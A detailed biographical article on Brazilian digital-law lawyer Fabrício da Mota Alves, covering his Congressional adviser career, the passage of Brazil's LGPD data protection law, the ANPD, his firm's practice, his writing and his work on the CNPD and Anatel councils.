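# Fabrício da Mota Alves: from Federal Senate adviser to digital-law practitioner in Brasília

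## Who is Fabrício da Mota Alves, and what did he do in Congress?

Fabrício da Mota Alves is a Brazilian lawyer who works on digital law and the protection of personal data. He practises in Brasília, the capital, as a partner at Serur Advogados. From August 2005 until January 2019 he worked for Brazil's National Congress as a legislative adviser, one of the staff who research, draft and analyse bills for its members. In those years Congress debated and passed the country's general data protection law (LGPD, from its Portuguese initials).

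In August 2026, Mota Alves was chairing the Consultative Council of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. He said so on the 10th of that month, at a special Senate session marking Brazil's first National Data Protection Day. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), Senator Eduardo Gomes calls him to speak as a member of the national data protection council. Mota Alves begins by correcting the title, saying that he had been proud to sit on that council but now served on, and presided over, Anatel's.

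### Training and first jobs

Most of the facts about Mota Alves's education and employment come from him. The fullest account is his LinkedIn CV, *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, from about April 2024, a copy of which is in a federal government file. It lists a law degree at UDF, a university in Brasília, from 1996 to 2001, and a postgraduate course in tax law at Universidade Cândido Mendes in 2002 and 2003. The course was *lato sensu*, the Brazilian term for specialist training that does not lead to a master's degree.

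He interned at the firm Villemor Amaral for most of 2000, then moved that October to TozziniFreire Advogados, a large business law firm, where he stayed until August 2005. He lists his only job title there as *advogado pleno*, or mid-level lawyer, but he did not finish his degree until 2001, so this was presumably his final position at the firm.

Nothing he lists from this period concerns data protection. The first technology course he lists is a Microsoft data science programme on the online platform edX, in 2016. In 2020 he took a course at Maastricht University in the Netherlands for data protection officers, who oversee how organisations handle personal data. He then lists an advanced master's degree (LL.M.) in privacy, cybersecurity and data management at the same university, dated 2021–2023.

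He studied for the LL.M. at Maastricht, but it is unclear whether he completed it. His CV lists a start and an end year but no graduation. His firm's profile of him, Serur Advogados' *Fabricio da Mota Alves*, doesn't list Maastricht under education, though it does list an MBA in information security from IGTI that is missing from the CV. The omission is only weak evidence against the degree, because the profile is out of date in at least one respect: it still presents him as the Senate's representative on the national data protection council.

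### Thirteen years as a legislative adviser

He went straight from TozziniFreire to the Senate. According to his LinkedIn CV, he was a legislative adviser there from August 2005 to July 2008, held the same title at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, from August 2008 to January 2010, and returned to the Senate from February 2010 to January 2019. By these dates, he worked in Congress for thirteen and a half years without a gap. He also taught constitutional law for part of this time, and from January 2016 he ran his own law practice alongside the Senate post.

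A legislative adviser typically works for a particular member, party leadership or committee. The work includes reading new bills, preparing amendments and reports, briefing the member before votes and talking to the ministries and interest groups that want a text changed. A training course for parliamentary advisers that Senado Federal (2025) announced in its staff bulletin has modules on the adviser's role in the legislative process, the public budget and running a senator's office. The Senate also employs career consultants, who enter by public examination and write studies for any senator who asks. Mota Alves does not describe himself as one of them.

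It is harder to establish whom he worked for. He names no senator, deputy, party or committee for any of the three periods, and he lists no bills. The titles of his articles hint at his interests. One follows the Maria da Penha Law, Brazil's 2006 statute against domestic violence, from the first discussions to approval. He was on the Senate staff when it passed, but the title doesn't show whether he worked on it. His role in the LGPD is similarly unclear, although his firm does make a claim about his involvement.

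### What the LGPD does

The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. In the week the Senate approved the bill, the news outlet Brasil de Fato explained that it covers any data that can identify someone, from social network posts to the form a customer fills in at a pharmacy. A company may collect only the data it needs for the service it offers. The bill provided for fines of up to R$50 million for violations.

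Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data for its own justified purposes unless the person's rights outweigh them. Public bodies have duties too, and the Senate has had to prepare its own staff. Senado Federal's *Cartilha de Orientações sobre a Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2024) includes a section on the role of the Senate employee. The data protection law does not cover criminal investigation.

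Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who worked on the first draft of the LGPD, described the law's main change at a fifth-anniversary hearing of the Senate's committee on communication and digital law (Senado Federal, *3ª Reunião*, 2023). She said that older privacy rules protected secrets and intimate facts, while the LGPD treats all personal data as deserving protection, because harmless-looking items can yield sensitive conclusions. Her example was a shop in the United States that inferred a teenager's pregnancy from her purchases.

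### How Congress passed it

Schertel Mendes and the jurist Danilo Doneda worked on the first version at the Ministry of Justice in 2009, and it went out to public consultation in 2010. Mota Alves was then at the Chamber and about to return to the Senate. He credits Doneda with helping to write the draft and has described his own involvement only in connection with Congress.

The Senate's work began separately in August 2013, when it received a bill by Senator Antonio Carlos Valadares on the protection and use of personal data, PLS 330/2013. Two more bills followed in 2014, and Senator Aloysio Nunes Ferreira considered all three in one committee report. One came from a parliamentary inquiry into espionage and dealt with handing Brazilians' data to foreign bodies. The other, by Senator Vital do Rêgo, set out principles and rights. Mota Alves was on the Senate staff from the time the first bill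 arrived until the Senate shelved it, so he could have worked on them. The official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei do Senado n° 330, de 2013* (2013), lists committees, motions and rapporteurs (the members who report on a bill and recommend how to vote), but files of this kind seldom record advisers' work.

By 2018 Ricardo Ferraço, of the state of Espírito Santo, was the rapporteur in the Senate's Economic Affairs Committee. On 17 April he chaired a thematic debate on the Valadares bill in the Senate (Senado Federal, *48ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2018). The text that became law, however, came from the Chamber of Deputies. It grew out of the ministry's draft and went through four rounds of negotiation among business, academics and civil society, according to Congresso em Foco's *Os desafios e a urgência da lei de proteção de dados pessoais*. The Chamber approved it at the end of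 May, on a report by Deputy Orlando Silva, and in the Senate it became PLC 53/2018, again with Ferraço as rapporteur.

The last stage took little more than a week. Ferraço presented his report on 2 July. The next day he supplemented his opinion in *Parecer (SF) Nº 64, de 2018* (Ferraço, 2018), and the committee approved his request to treat the bill as urgent (*Requerimento da Comissão de Assuntos Econômicos n° 46, de 2018*). The full Senate passed the bill on 10 July. Brasil de Fato reported that the vote was unanimous and left the substance of the Chamber's text unchanged. The Senate shelved the Valadares bill the same day because the new text had superseded it.

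Congresso em Foco's *Lei para proteger dados ameaça cadastro positivo* (2018) describes behind-the-scenes talks with President Michel Temer's government over the *cadastro positivo*, a register of people's records as good payers. The government's envoys pressed for changes. Ferraço and his team replied that the consent rule would stay, since another provision already allowed access to data where the protection of credit required it. Temer's side also tried, without success, to exempt the managers of credit databases from penalties. Advisers do much of their work in negotiations like these, but Mota Alves does not say he was on Ferraço's team.

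His firm says he "actively participated" in the legislative process that led to the LGPD. His own public statements are more modest. At the 2023 hearing, he told the Senado Federal that he had followed the subject closely as a parliamentary adviser there. At Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião* (2022) of the science and technology committee, he said that he and several others present had taken part "in some degree", with greater or lesser intensity. He singled out Schertel Mendes as a very extensive participant.

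The tributes at these hearings do not independently confirm Mota Alves's role. In a 2023 speech, Bruno Bioni, founder of the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, called Schertel Mendes and Doneda the mother and father of the law and greeted Mota Alves as a colleague on the national data protection council. It is reasonable to accept that Mota Alves followed the bill from inside the Senate and had some hand in the work, but the word "actively" comes only from his firm's description.

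### The authority and the constitutional amendment

Temer signed the LGPD on 14 August 2018 but vetoed the part that created a national authority to enforce it. Congress had wanted a regulator linked to the Ministry of Justice, as Congresso em Foco's *Lei de dados requer cooperação judicial mundial para obter plena eficácia* explained while the bill awaited the president's decision. The objection was procedural, because under the constitution only the president may propose a law that creates a body within the executive, and legislators had added this one themselves.

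Temer then created the authority, the ANPD, through Provisional Measure 869 of 27 December 2018. A provisional measure has the force of law as soon as the president issues it, but it lapses unless Congress converts it into an ordinary law. A joint committee of the two houses, chaired by Gomes, examined this one in 2019. Bioni recalled in 2023 that it had dealt with the powers lost in the veto and with fixed terms and security of tenure for the directors. The measure became Law 13.853 in July 2019.

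The ANPD started work in 2020 as a body attached to the presidency. In 2022 it became a special *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal personality and more independence, and a 2026 law turned it into a regulatory agency. The LGPD took effect in 2020. Congress had considered delaying it because of the pandemic but postponed only the penalties.

Constitutional Amendment 115 began as a proposal, PEC 17/2019. Gomes was its first signatory, and Senator Simone Tebet was its rapporteur when it first went through the Senate in July 2019, according to Brasil de Fato. In 2020, while the proposal was still in Congress, the Supreme Court recognised data protection as a right separate from privacy in a case involving IBGE, the national statistics institute. Congress promulgated the amendment in February 2022. It expressly added the right to Article 5 of the constitution, which lists fundamental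 rights, and gave the federal government exclusive power to organise and supervise data protection, so that states and municipalities could not set up rival regimes.

Mota Alves was still a Senate adviser when Temer issued the provisional measure, though he has not said he worked on it. He left the following month, before the joint committee did its work and before either house passed the amendment.

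### In what capacity he helped Eduardo Gomes

This chronology bears on what Alves told the Senado Federal at the 2026 session. Addressing Gomes, he listed three of the senator's contributions: chairing the joint committee on the ANPD, being the first to sign the constitutional amendment, and proposing the law that created the National Data Protection Day. He said his own research and legal analysis had helped to shape these initiatives and many others. He also spoke of friendship and of the senator's confidence in him, but did not say what position he had held at the time.

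It cannot have been the staff post on his CV, since all three initiatives date from 2019 or later. The LGPD's rapporteur in the Senate in 2018 was Ferraço, as the committee's documents and Congresso em Foco's report of the final vote confirm, and Gomes entered the Senate only in February 2019. Gomes said in his speech that morning that he had been the rapporteur, which could wrongly suggest that Mota Alves assisted him in 2018 while still an adviser. Speakers at the session generally used the word loosely. Bioni, for example, called Gomes the rapporteur of the constitutional amendment, a role that had been Tebet's.

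From February 2019 Mota Alves was a partner in private law firms, first Garcia de Souza Advogados and, from January 2021, Serur Advogados. In May 2021 he began coordinating a working group on the LGPD for the services-sector caucus, and that August he took up the Senate's seat on the national data protection council. Serur's profile also lists him, without a date, as legal coordinator of the Chamber of Deputies' parliamentary front on data protection. The caucus and council posts came well after the joint committee and the first Senate votes on the amendment, and the front belongs to the Chamber, where Gomes no longer sat. He was therefore most likely helping on those two measures as an outside lawyer whom the senator trusted. Whether anyone paid him is not documented. In 2026 he greeted Gomes's staff by name and did not count himself among them, which is consistent with that role. Gomes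 thanked him for the speech but did not comment on his claim to have helped, so the only account of the help is still his own.

National Data Protection Day is the only initiative for which the official transcripts show his contribution. Gomes had first proposed 28 January, the date European countries observe. At the hearing of 23 June 2022, before there was a bill, the head of the ANPD and the European Union's representative both supported that date. Shortly afterwards, Mota Alves suggested that the Senado Federal consider 14 August, the anniversary of the LGPD's signing, which he thought would mean more to Brazilians. Gomes said in 2026 that he had originally intended the bill to use 14 August. Other speakers at the hearing had also argued against January, which falls in the Brazilian summer holidays, so Mota Alves's suggestion may not have been decisive. Doneda died in December 2022, while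 the bill was before Congress, and legislators changed the date to 17 July, his birthday.

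## What has he done in private practice, teaching and writing?

Mota Alves was already in private practice while he worked for Congress. On his LinkedIn CV, he dates his own firm, Mota Alves Advocacia, from January 2016 to January 2019, the month he left the Senate. He also lists earlier work as an associate consultant at Degrazia e Barbosa, a law firm in Brasília, from July 2007 to December 2011, alongside posts in both houses. He doesn't describe the clients or the work at either firm.

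In February 2019 he became a partner at Garcia de Souza Advogados, where he ran the data protection, technology and innovation practice from Brasília and São Paulo. The LGPD had passed but would not take effect until 2020. He moved to Serur Advogados in January 2021 as the partner in charge of digital law, privacy and data protection.

Serur Advogados, a business law firm with offices in São Paulo, Recife and Brasília, lists Mota Alves among its partners on its website. The list is undated and gives his fields as administrative and regulatory law, digital law and government relations.

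### What the practice does for a client

Serur Advogados' English-language brochure, *Digital Law, Privacy and Data Protection*, starts with compliance programmes. The firm's lawyers map how a client collects and uses personal data, analyse the risks, write or revise its internal policies and contracts, and train its staff.

Serur prepares two kinds of formal assessment that some uses of data need. An impact report describes a use of data that could harm people and the measures that would reduce the risk. A client that relies on legitimate interest also needs a balancing test to justify doing so.

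A longer brochure in Portuguese, Serur Advogados' *Direito Digital, Privacidade e Proteção de Dados*, also lists the routine work of a client's data protection officer among the firm's services. Serur's lawyers can update the record of what the client does with personal data, draft privacy notices and help answer people who write in about their data. The firm can also lend a client one of its lawyers temporarily, follow bills in Congress and new rules from the ANPD, and warn the client of changes that affect it.

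The LGPD requires an organization to report a data breach to the ANPD and to the people affected if the breach could cause them significant risk or harm. After a breach, Serur helps clients assess that risk and advises them in their dealings with the regulator. It also acts for clients in ANPD inspections, in complaints by individuals and in court.

The Portuguese brochure lists the sectors the practice serves, including banking, telecommunications, online retail, mining and the car industry. It presents a team of Mota Alves, as partner, and two other lawyers, Gabriela Gandelman Torina and Loueine Chrystie de Lima Barros. These are sales documents that name no clients or cases, so they show what the firm offers but not how Mota Alves has fared in disputes. The only work they credit to him by name is bringing Serur's own systems and procedures into line with the LGPD.

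### Government relations and the caucuses

Serur also sells advice on dealing with government, and it uses his years in Congress there. In its brochure for that practice, Serur Advogados (2023) presents him as a key professional and a former "senior" legislative adviser to the Senate. His CV gives the title without "senior". The Portuguese version of the brochure claims that the firm's professionals took part in the LGPD and the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers. The claim covers the professionals as a group, so it isn't evidence that Mota Alves worked on the Marco Civil.

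He has also worked in this field for parliamentary caucuses (*frentes parlamentares*), cross-party groups of legislators with a common cause. Outside specialists often help with their technical work. Mota Alves began coordinating the services-sector caucus's working group on the LGPD in May 2021, three months before the law's penalties came into force, and listed the role as current in about April 2024. He doesn't say what the group proposed or whether any of its proposals reached a bill.

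Serur's profile of him calls him the legal coordinator of the Chamber of Deputies' caucus on data protection. He leaves the post off his CV, which lists even an eight-month teaching job at an exam-preparation school. He may have been coordinator only briefly or informally.

### Teaching

Mota Alves has taught for most of his career, and his subjects have changed with his practice. His first post, in 2004 and 2005, was at Faculdade CNEC in Unaí, Minas Gerais, where he taught public international law, legal ethics and the philosophy of law. From 2007 to 2011 he taught constitutional law at two colleges in Sobradinho, in the Federal District. For part of that time he also tutored on a distance-learning postgraduate course in the same subject, and later became its academic coordinator.

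His first listed course on internet law was on the Marco Civil, which he taught in October 2015 at Gran Cursos, an exam-preparation school. He began teaching data protection in 2018, at Opice Blum Academy in April and then in June at Insper, a São Paulo university, and IDP, a law school in Brasília. The IDP course was an extension course run with ITS, a technology-policy institute in Rio de Janeiro. All three courses began before Temer signed the LGPD, Brazil's first general data protection law, that August.

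Since April 2019 he has been a guest lecturer on a course for data protection officers at FGV, a university in Rio de Janeiro. He taught data protection to postgraduates in corporate and agribusiness law at the Catholic university of Paraná (PUC Paraná) from 2019 to 2021, then moved to a programme on digital law and cybersecurity. He listed both the FGV and PUC Paraná posts as current in 2024. He held most of these posts as a guest or on short professional courses, which is common for practising lawyers in Brazil.

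He has also explained the law to a wider public. From 2014 to 2016 he advised *Radioatividade*, a programme on the broadcaster Jovem Pan, on law and technology. He later wrote a weekly digital-law column for the website Análise Jurídica. From 2016 to 2021 he commented on news and court decisions for an observatory of the Marco Civil.

### The bar, the electoral court and the European Commission

Mota Alves began his work for the OAB, the Brazilian bar association, in its Federal District section, where he sat on the constitutional affairs committee from 2007 to 2009 and the innovation committee from 2016 to 2018. In April 2019 he joined the data protection committee of the OAB's federal council, and in February 2023 he became vice-president of the council's committee on digital law.

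Besides holding these committee seats, he became the Federal District section's data protection officer in October 2023, a role he had trained for at Maastricht. It is the only post on his CV in which he does this job himself rather than advising or teaching those who do.

Mota Alves received two temporary appointments soon after he left the Senate. In February 2019 he joined a working group at the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. The group, under Justice Edson Fachin, was to study how to put the electoral rules in order after Congress had repeatedly amended them. Mota Alves worked on election advertising for a year.

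From April to October 2019 he was also an expert on Brazil for a European Commission project to make countries' data protection rules more alike. His title was "non-key expert", the Commission's term for a specialist outside the core team whom a contractor brings in for particular tasks. Neither appointment depended on his firm, and both suggest that by 2019 institutions outside Congress regarded him as a specialist.

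### Writing on violence against women

His earliest known article is about the Maria da Penha Law on domestic violence. The law is named after Maria da Penha Fernandes, whose husband tried twice to kill her in 1983 and remained free for years despite two convictions. In 2001 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States, called on Brazil to reform its laws.

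*Lei Maria da Penha* (Brito and Sampaio, 2012) quotes and paraphrases the article Mota Alves published online in 2006. He argued that Brazil had to act more forcefully against domestic violence and needed clearer, more effective laws to do so. He then traced the bill's history. A group of ministries and other federal bodies, led by the secretariat for women's policies, drafted it, and the president sent it to Congress in December 2004. Both houses changed the text. In Mota Alves's view, the deepest changes came from the constitution and justice committee of the Senate, where he was then working.

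He also set out how the law changed criminal procedure and punishment. A judge could now detain a suspect before trial to make him obey a protective order. Domestic violence became grounds for a longer sentence. Causing bodily injury at home would carry three months to three years in detention, and a third more if the victim had a disability.

Judges later disagreed about how strictly to apply the law. Brito and Sampaio describe a 2010 case in which Hamilton Carvalhido, the acting president of the Superior Court of Justice, let a man convicted of minor domestic assault do community service. The trial judge had argued that refusing this option would only harm society.

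Mota Alves returned to the Maria da Penha Law in an article on bill 5555/2013, which dealt with "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate images without consent. His CV gives only the article's title, in which he judges that the proposal "needs improvement" (*carece de aperfeiçoamento*). According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei da Câmara Nº 18, de 2017* (2017), the Chamber's version would have made exposing someone's sexual intimacy a crime. It would also have classed the violation of a woman's intimacy as a form of domestic violence and added "communication" to the rights the Maria da Penha Law guarantees women.

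The Senate also found faults in the bill's text. The Senate rapporteur reported that the human rights committee had dropped the right to communication because the constitution already protected it. The committee classed the violation of intimacy as psychological violence and raised the penalty for the new crime. There is no sign that Mota Alves's article prompted these changes, and it isn't clear that he wanted them. Congress eventually made it a crime to share intimate images without consent through another statute, Law 13.718 of 2018. That December, Bill 5555 became Law 13.772, which kept the rule on psychological violence and made it a crime to record intimate scenes without consent.

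### Can a judge suspend an online service?

Mota Alves took a firmer position in a dispute over WhatsApp. In February 2015 a judge in Teresina, the capital of Piauí state, ordered the messaging service suspended throughout Brazil. Other judges issued similar orders. Jorge Galvão, a lawyer who challenged the practice before the Supreme Court, counted at least three and said they had astonished Brazilians.

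The argument depended on Article 12 of the Marco Civil, which lists penalties for internet companies that break Articles 10 and 11. Those articles protect the privacy of users' data and communications and require companies to follow Brazilian law when they handle them. The penalties include "temporary suspension" of the activities covered by Article 11 and a ban on carrying them out.

On a narrow reading, a judge may use Article 12 only against a company that has broken the privacy rules, and may stop only its handling of data. A company that fails to give the police a suspect's messages may have disobeyed a court without violating anyone's privacy. On the broader reading, Article 12 lets judges shut down a service that defies Brazilian law or the courts.

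Mota Alves objected to court-ordered suspensions in an article whose title translates as "The Marco Civil da Internet and the illegal judicial suspension of digital services". In another article, he commented on federal court decisions in São Paulo about the legal nature of the Article 12 penalties. ITS (2017) also objected to the suspensions, in a commentary on the Marco Civil that traced a mistaken interpretation of Article 12 to the Piauí order.

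Supreme Court justices have since supported the other side. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the social network X, which had defied court orders and had no legal representative in Brazil, and a panel of the court upheld his decision. Brasil de Fato reported that Justice Cristiano Zanin cited the Marco Civil's provisions on temporary suspension and found that the penalties had a basis in Brazilian law. Justice Cármen Lúcia relied on the constitution instead, reasoning that foreign companies may operate in Brazil only if they respect its laws.

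The two cases differ because the WhatsApp orders arose from criminal investigations, while X had refused to obey the Supreme Court itself. Mota Alves published his article before the X case, so it does not show what he thought of that decision. Still, Zanin's use of the Marco Civil is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of Article 12.

### Writing on data protection

His largest publishing project is *Comentários aos Regulamentos e Orientações da ANPD* (Lima and Alves, 2022), a book for practitioners. He coordinated it with the lawyer Ana Paula Canto de Lima, and Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote the preface. Its twenty chapters discuss the ANPD's first rules and guides one by one. Subjects include security breaches, small businesses, election campaigns and the joint response of four public bodies to WhatsApp's new privacy policy.

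Mota Alves and Rodrigo Borges Valadão, a former data protection officer at the Rio de Janeiro state attorney's office, wrote the chapter on the state's "secondary" use of data. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For example, a health ministry might want to use addresses that people gave to the tax office. The LGPD makes this difficult because it requires a specific purpose for each use and forbids later uses that are incompatible with that purpose.

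The two authors first distinguish purpose as a general principle of the law from purpose as a condition that a public body must meet before it uses data at all. They then look for a legal basis for secondary use by the state and set out requirements for making it legitimate. In a later chapter on an ANPD technical note about Serpro, the federal data-processing company, Lima and two co-authors discuss a related conflict and review the arguments of the ANPD and the tax authority.

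In his preface to *Do Digital ao Direito*, a collection of essays on the LGPD edited by Winkler (2026), Mota Alves argued more broadly that data protection is a means of securing human dignity in the digital age, not an end in itself. He called the LGPD only the beginning, because artificial intelligence, connected devices and blockchain will keep raising new legal problems. Adriana Antunes Winkler had chaired the privacy committee of the OAB's Federal District section, and most contributors were current or former members.

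In the preface, he also praised his own profession. He argued that the people who did most to bring about Brazil's data protection law were essentially jurists and lawyers, and that lawyers should now lead in shaping new digital rights. The first claim fits the early drafts, since Schertel Mendes and Doneda were both jurists, but it leaves out the businesses, academics and civil society groups that negotiated the text in the Chamber. He also cited Article 133 of the constitution as making the OAB essential to the administration of justice, although the article refers to the individual lawyer.

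## What has he done on public councils, and what does he argue about data protection?

Mota Alves also advised the ANPD in an official role while practising law and writing about its rules. In August 2021 he took the Senate's seat on the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD), where government, business, unions, researchers and civil society advise the regulator. He later joined the equivalent council at Anatel.

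### How the CNPD works

During his term the council had 23 unpaid members, each with an alternate. Under the CNPD's internal rules (2022), ten seats belonged to official bodies. The federal executive held five, and the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies, the CNJ, the public prosecutors' national council and the Internet Steering Committee held one each. Of the other thirteen, civil society organisations held three, research institutions three, business five and labour two.

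The Senate, like the other official bodies, chose its own representative. It picked Mota Alves, a lawyer from outside its staff. For the remaining seats, organisations proposed candidates in response to public calls, and the ANPD's directors sent the president of Brazil a shortlist of three. The president made all the appointments.

The thirteen members from outside the state served two years and could serve a second term. The internal rules set no such limit for representatives of the official bodies, which could replace them at any time. However, CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2022* (2022) describes the two-year term as applying to everyone, so it is unclear whether Mota Alves had a fixed term.

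The council could propose guidelines for a national data protection policy, report each year on how the government carried it out, suggest action to the ANPD, hold hearings and inform the public. It voted by simple majority, but its decisions did not bind the ANPD.

### What the first council did

The first council's members did not meet until November 2021, and then spent months arguing about the internal rules. Bioni (2023), in *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023*, recalled that the members could not agree on a draft from the office of the president's chief of staff. He held a civil society seat and wanted the meetings to be public and broadcast, but the final rules, approved in March 2022, did not require this.

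It also left the council's president as the only person who could call a meeting. The government that took office in January 2023 had still not appointed anyone to that post by June, and the council had not met since December.

In its one full year of work, the council made twelve formal decisions and set up five working groups. It sent the ANPD comments on transfers of personal data abroad and suggested topics for the ANPD's next rules. It also supported the 2022 measure that made the ANPD more independent, but asked Congress not to use it to change people's rights under the LGPD. Its most important legal task was to contribute to the national policy. One working group collected 161 suggestions, but Bioni judged that the council had made no significant progress.

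Mota Alves coordinated the working group on the LGPD in the public sector. In March 2022, members had suggested creating the group, partly so that more of them could take part in working groups, according to minutes of the CNPD (2022). The president of the CNPD (2022) signed an order that December listing him as coordinator, but the order amended the group's membership, so it does not show whether he had led the group from the start.

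His group heard twelve specialists, including his co-author Rodrigo Borges Valadão, and held two public hearings. It examined the ANPD's guide to the use of personal data by public bodies and the procedure for penalising those that break the law. The December order gave all five groups until 31 March 2023 to finish. The full council had to approve their final reports, but it did not meet in those months, so it probably did not vote on one from his group before June.

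According to Bioni, the ANPD asked the council which of the LGPD's legal bases an organisation could rely on when it used children's data. Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Mota Alves and others argued that it was too early for the council to take a position on such a complex subject. The council then heard two outside specialists, and most members concluded that all the legal bases were available. Bioni dissented, but he does not mention how Mota Alves voted.

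The two men also worked together on National Data Protection Day. After Doneda died, Mota Alves joined Bioni and another member, Débora Sirotheau, in urging the Senate to move the date to Doneda's birthday.

It is not clear when he left the council. Mota Alves still listed the seat as current on his CV in about April 2024. That June, Data Privacy Brasil (2024) published a text about reappointment for the 2024–2026 term, so his term most likely ended when the council changed. Some members stayed longer, though. Presidência da República's *Decretos de 31 de março de 2025* (2025) released Natasha Torres Gil Nunes, who had also sat on the first council. Mota Alves had certainly left by August 2026, when he corrected his introduction at the Senate session.

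### Anatel's Consultative Council

Anatel's Consultative Council advises the agency's board of directors, which regulates telecommunications. According to Anatel's *Reforma do Regimento Interno*, the council gives opinions on government telecoms policy and on which services the state should guarantee as rights. It also reviews the board's annual reports and can send the board proposals and requests for information.

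Under the General Telecommunications Law of 1997, the council includes representatives of the Senate, the Chamber, the executive, telecoms companies, users and wider society. Members serve unpaid three-year terms and elect a president from among themselves for one year.

The Senate nominated Mota Alves, probably in 2024, the date of the Anatel case file that holds his CV with the papers of the Senate's representatives. His profile on Serur's website includes an undated headline about his taking office as president. He was president in August 2026, so he must have started after August 2025 unless his colleagues had re-elected him. He did not describe the council's work in his speech to the Senate that month.

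### The 2023 speech

At a Senate hearing marking the LGPD's fifth anniversary in August 2023, Mota Alves argued that Brazil had to move from raising awareness of the law to its "effective application" (Senado Federal, *3ª Reunião da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital*, 2023). He said some companies and public bodies still did not fully comply, and he wanted a proper assessment by the law's tenth anniversary of how far the country complied.

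He gave an economic reason as well as a legal one. The country was then discussing rules for sending personal data abroad, and he argued that Brazil would need to show real compliance to do business with countries whose data protection was more mature.

He also argued that the ANPD needed more resources. Most regulators supervise one sector, such as telecoms or medicines, but the ANPD is responsible for personal data in every sector, in a country of more than 200 million people.

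At the same hearing, the ANPD's president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, gave figures that support this. The authority was completing about one inspection a month and one set of rules every two or three months, which he said was too slow. It had no internal audit unit or communications office. He wanted to hire staff through a public examination and warned that any new duties would require more people and money.

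The courts were already applying the law much more often when Mota Alves spoke. Laura Schertel Mendes reported that her research project found about 600 rulings that directly applied the LGPD in its first year in force and just over a thousand in its second. She expected between 5,000 and 6,000 in the third. Much of the growth in the law's application came from lawsuits rather than from the regulator.

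Bioni was more concerned with whom the law protected. He wanted stronger enforcement against the state because poor people often have to hand over personal data to receive benefits. Mota Alves did not single out the public sector in this speech, though his working group had studied it.

### From authority to agency

By August 2026 the ANPD had much of the status Mota Alves had wanted for it. Law 15.352 turned the authority into a regulatory agency, and the Presidência da República (2026) abolished the old authority and gave the agency its full powers in a decree of 18 March 2026. Mota Alves told the Senado Federal that the agency now had its own career structure for staff and permission to hold its first public examination.

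The resources are harder to judge. João Brant, the president's communications secretary, said the government had secured a larger budget and new posts, but neither he nor Ortunho gave figures. Octavio Pieranti, a director of Anatel, described the increase in staff as still to come.

The agency now also helps enforce the ECA Digital, the law that protects children and adolescents online, and two decrees issued under the Marco Civil da Internet. One of the decrees requires platforms to take care to prevent the mass circulation of crimes against women. These duties involve the design and content of online services as well as personal data.

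Victor Fernandes, the justice ministry's secretary for digital rights, described some of the agency's recent cases. The agency had taken preventive action, together with the ministry's consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors, against a social network over fake nude images of women. It had also taken up cases about the use of biometric data in football stadiums and for recording attendance in state schools. Mota Alves suggested that the agency might need a new name, since data protection was no longer its only job.

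### Does the public know the law?

In the 2026 speech, Mota Alves returned to the subject of public awareness, which he had wanted to move beyond three years earlier. He said that a significant part of the population still did not know the LGPD and that no public body, at any level of government, had prioritized telling people about it. In his view, Brazil had a mature set of laws, but society had barely begun to absorb them.

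He cited no survey. Other speakers were more optimistic. Pieranti said that a culture of privacy had gained strength and that society was demanding more transparency. At the 2023 hearing, the federal judge Caroline Tauk had also seen a sign of greater awareness in the growing number of lawsuits, including simple claims by individuals. But people who sue are a small and unusual group, so the number of cases is weak evidence of what most Brazilians know.

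Mariana Moutinho, a federal public defender, pointed to a different obstacle. She cited a 2024 survey in which 84% of the population used the internet, but said that most poorer users went online only by phone, often with unstable connections. The small screen makes it harder to read a privacy policy or file a complaint about a data leak, so some of these people may be unable to use the LGPD even if they have heard of it.

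Mota Alves's criticism of public bodies is partly fair. They have worked on awareness, but this work does not show that any of them treated it as a priority. The CNPD has a legal duty to inform the public, and one of its first working groups was responsible for education. That group produced thirteen pieces of work and organised a public event in September 2022, but in December the council's president changed the group's subject to the rights of people whose data organisations use. Education returned as a theme in the second council's proposals for the national policy, which the CNPD divided among several thematic groups.

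The second council began that work only in late 2024, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2026). In August 2026, Bioni and Brant both described the policy as unfinished. Bioni wanted it to make the state use its power as a large buyer of technology, for example by requiring suppliers to build privacy into their products.

### Compliance and punishment

Mota Alves also argued that the LGPD was never meant mainly to punish, a view he attributed to Doneda. He said that organisations that fear fines treat privacy as a checklist for lawyers to audit, while those that accept data protection as a value treat it as part of the trust their business depends on. He also said that the state alone could not change people's habits.

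This is slightly at odds with his 2023 speech, in which he wanted to measure how far the country complied. An inspector can check whether a company has a privacy policy or reports a breach, but it is much harder to check whether its managers believe in privacy. Penalties may also give a reluctant company its first reason to act. But he did not argue for removing them, and the two speeches are compatible if compliance is a minimum. Although Bioni had wanted tougher enforcement against public bodies in 2023, he endorsed the call for a more positive approach.

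### Who should run the agency, and how much should it do?

In May 2026 the justice ministry published calls for new CNPD members. Mota Alves's most specific proposal was that they and the next ANPD directors should understand AI governance, digital law more broadly, the protection of children online, the economics of innovation and how to regulate across sectors. He called these basic skills for the job.

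The council's recent work supports him. A CNPD agenda (2025) listed working groups on AI, the ECA Digital, workers' data, and credit and fraud. Fernandes said that the council had since suggested digital platforms, fraud and platforms' duty of care as priorities for the ANPD's 2027–2028 rules. Members who knew only the LGPD would struggle with much of this. But the agenda also shows that the council was already working on these subjects before Alves spoke, and no single director needs to be an expert in all of them.

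Others want the agency to do less. ABES (2025), the software industry association, argued in a February 2025 list of priorities that the ANPD should be cautious about regulating AI and act only where the LGPD requires it, so that companies do not face overlapping rules from the ANPD, sector regulators and Congress. The government and Congress have since given the agency more responsibilities online, which does not resolve the concern about overlap.

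Ortunho had argued the opposite in 2023. He thought creating a separate authority for each new technology would itself cause conflicts, and that the ANPD's expertise made it a natural candidate for new duties. In 2026, Pieranti said Anatel would be ready for any digital responsibilities the government and Congress gave it.

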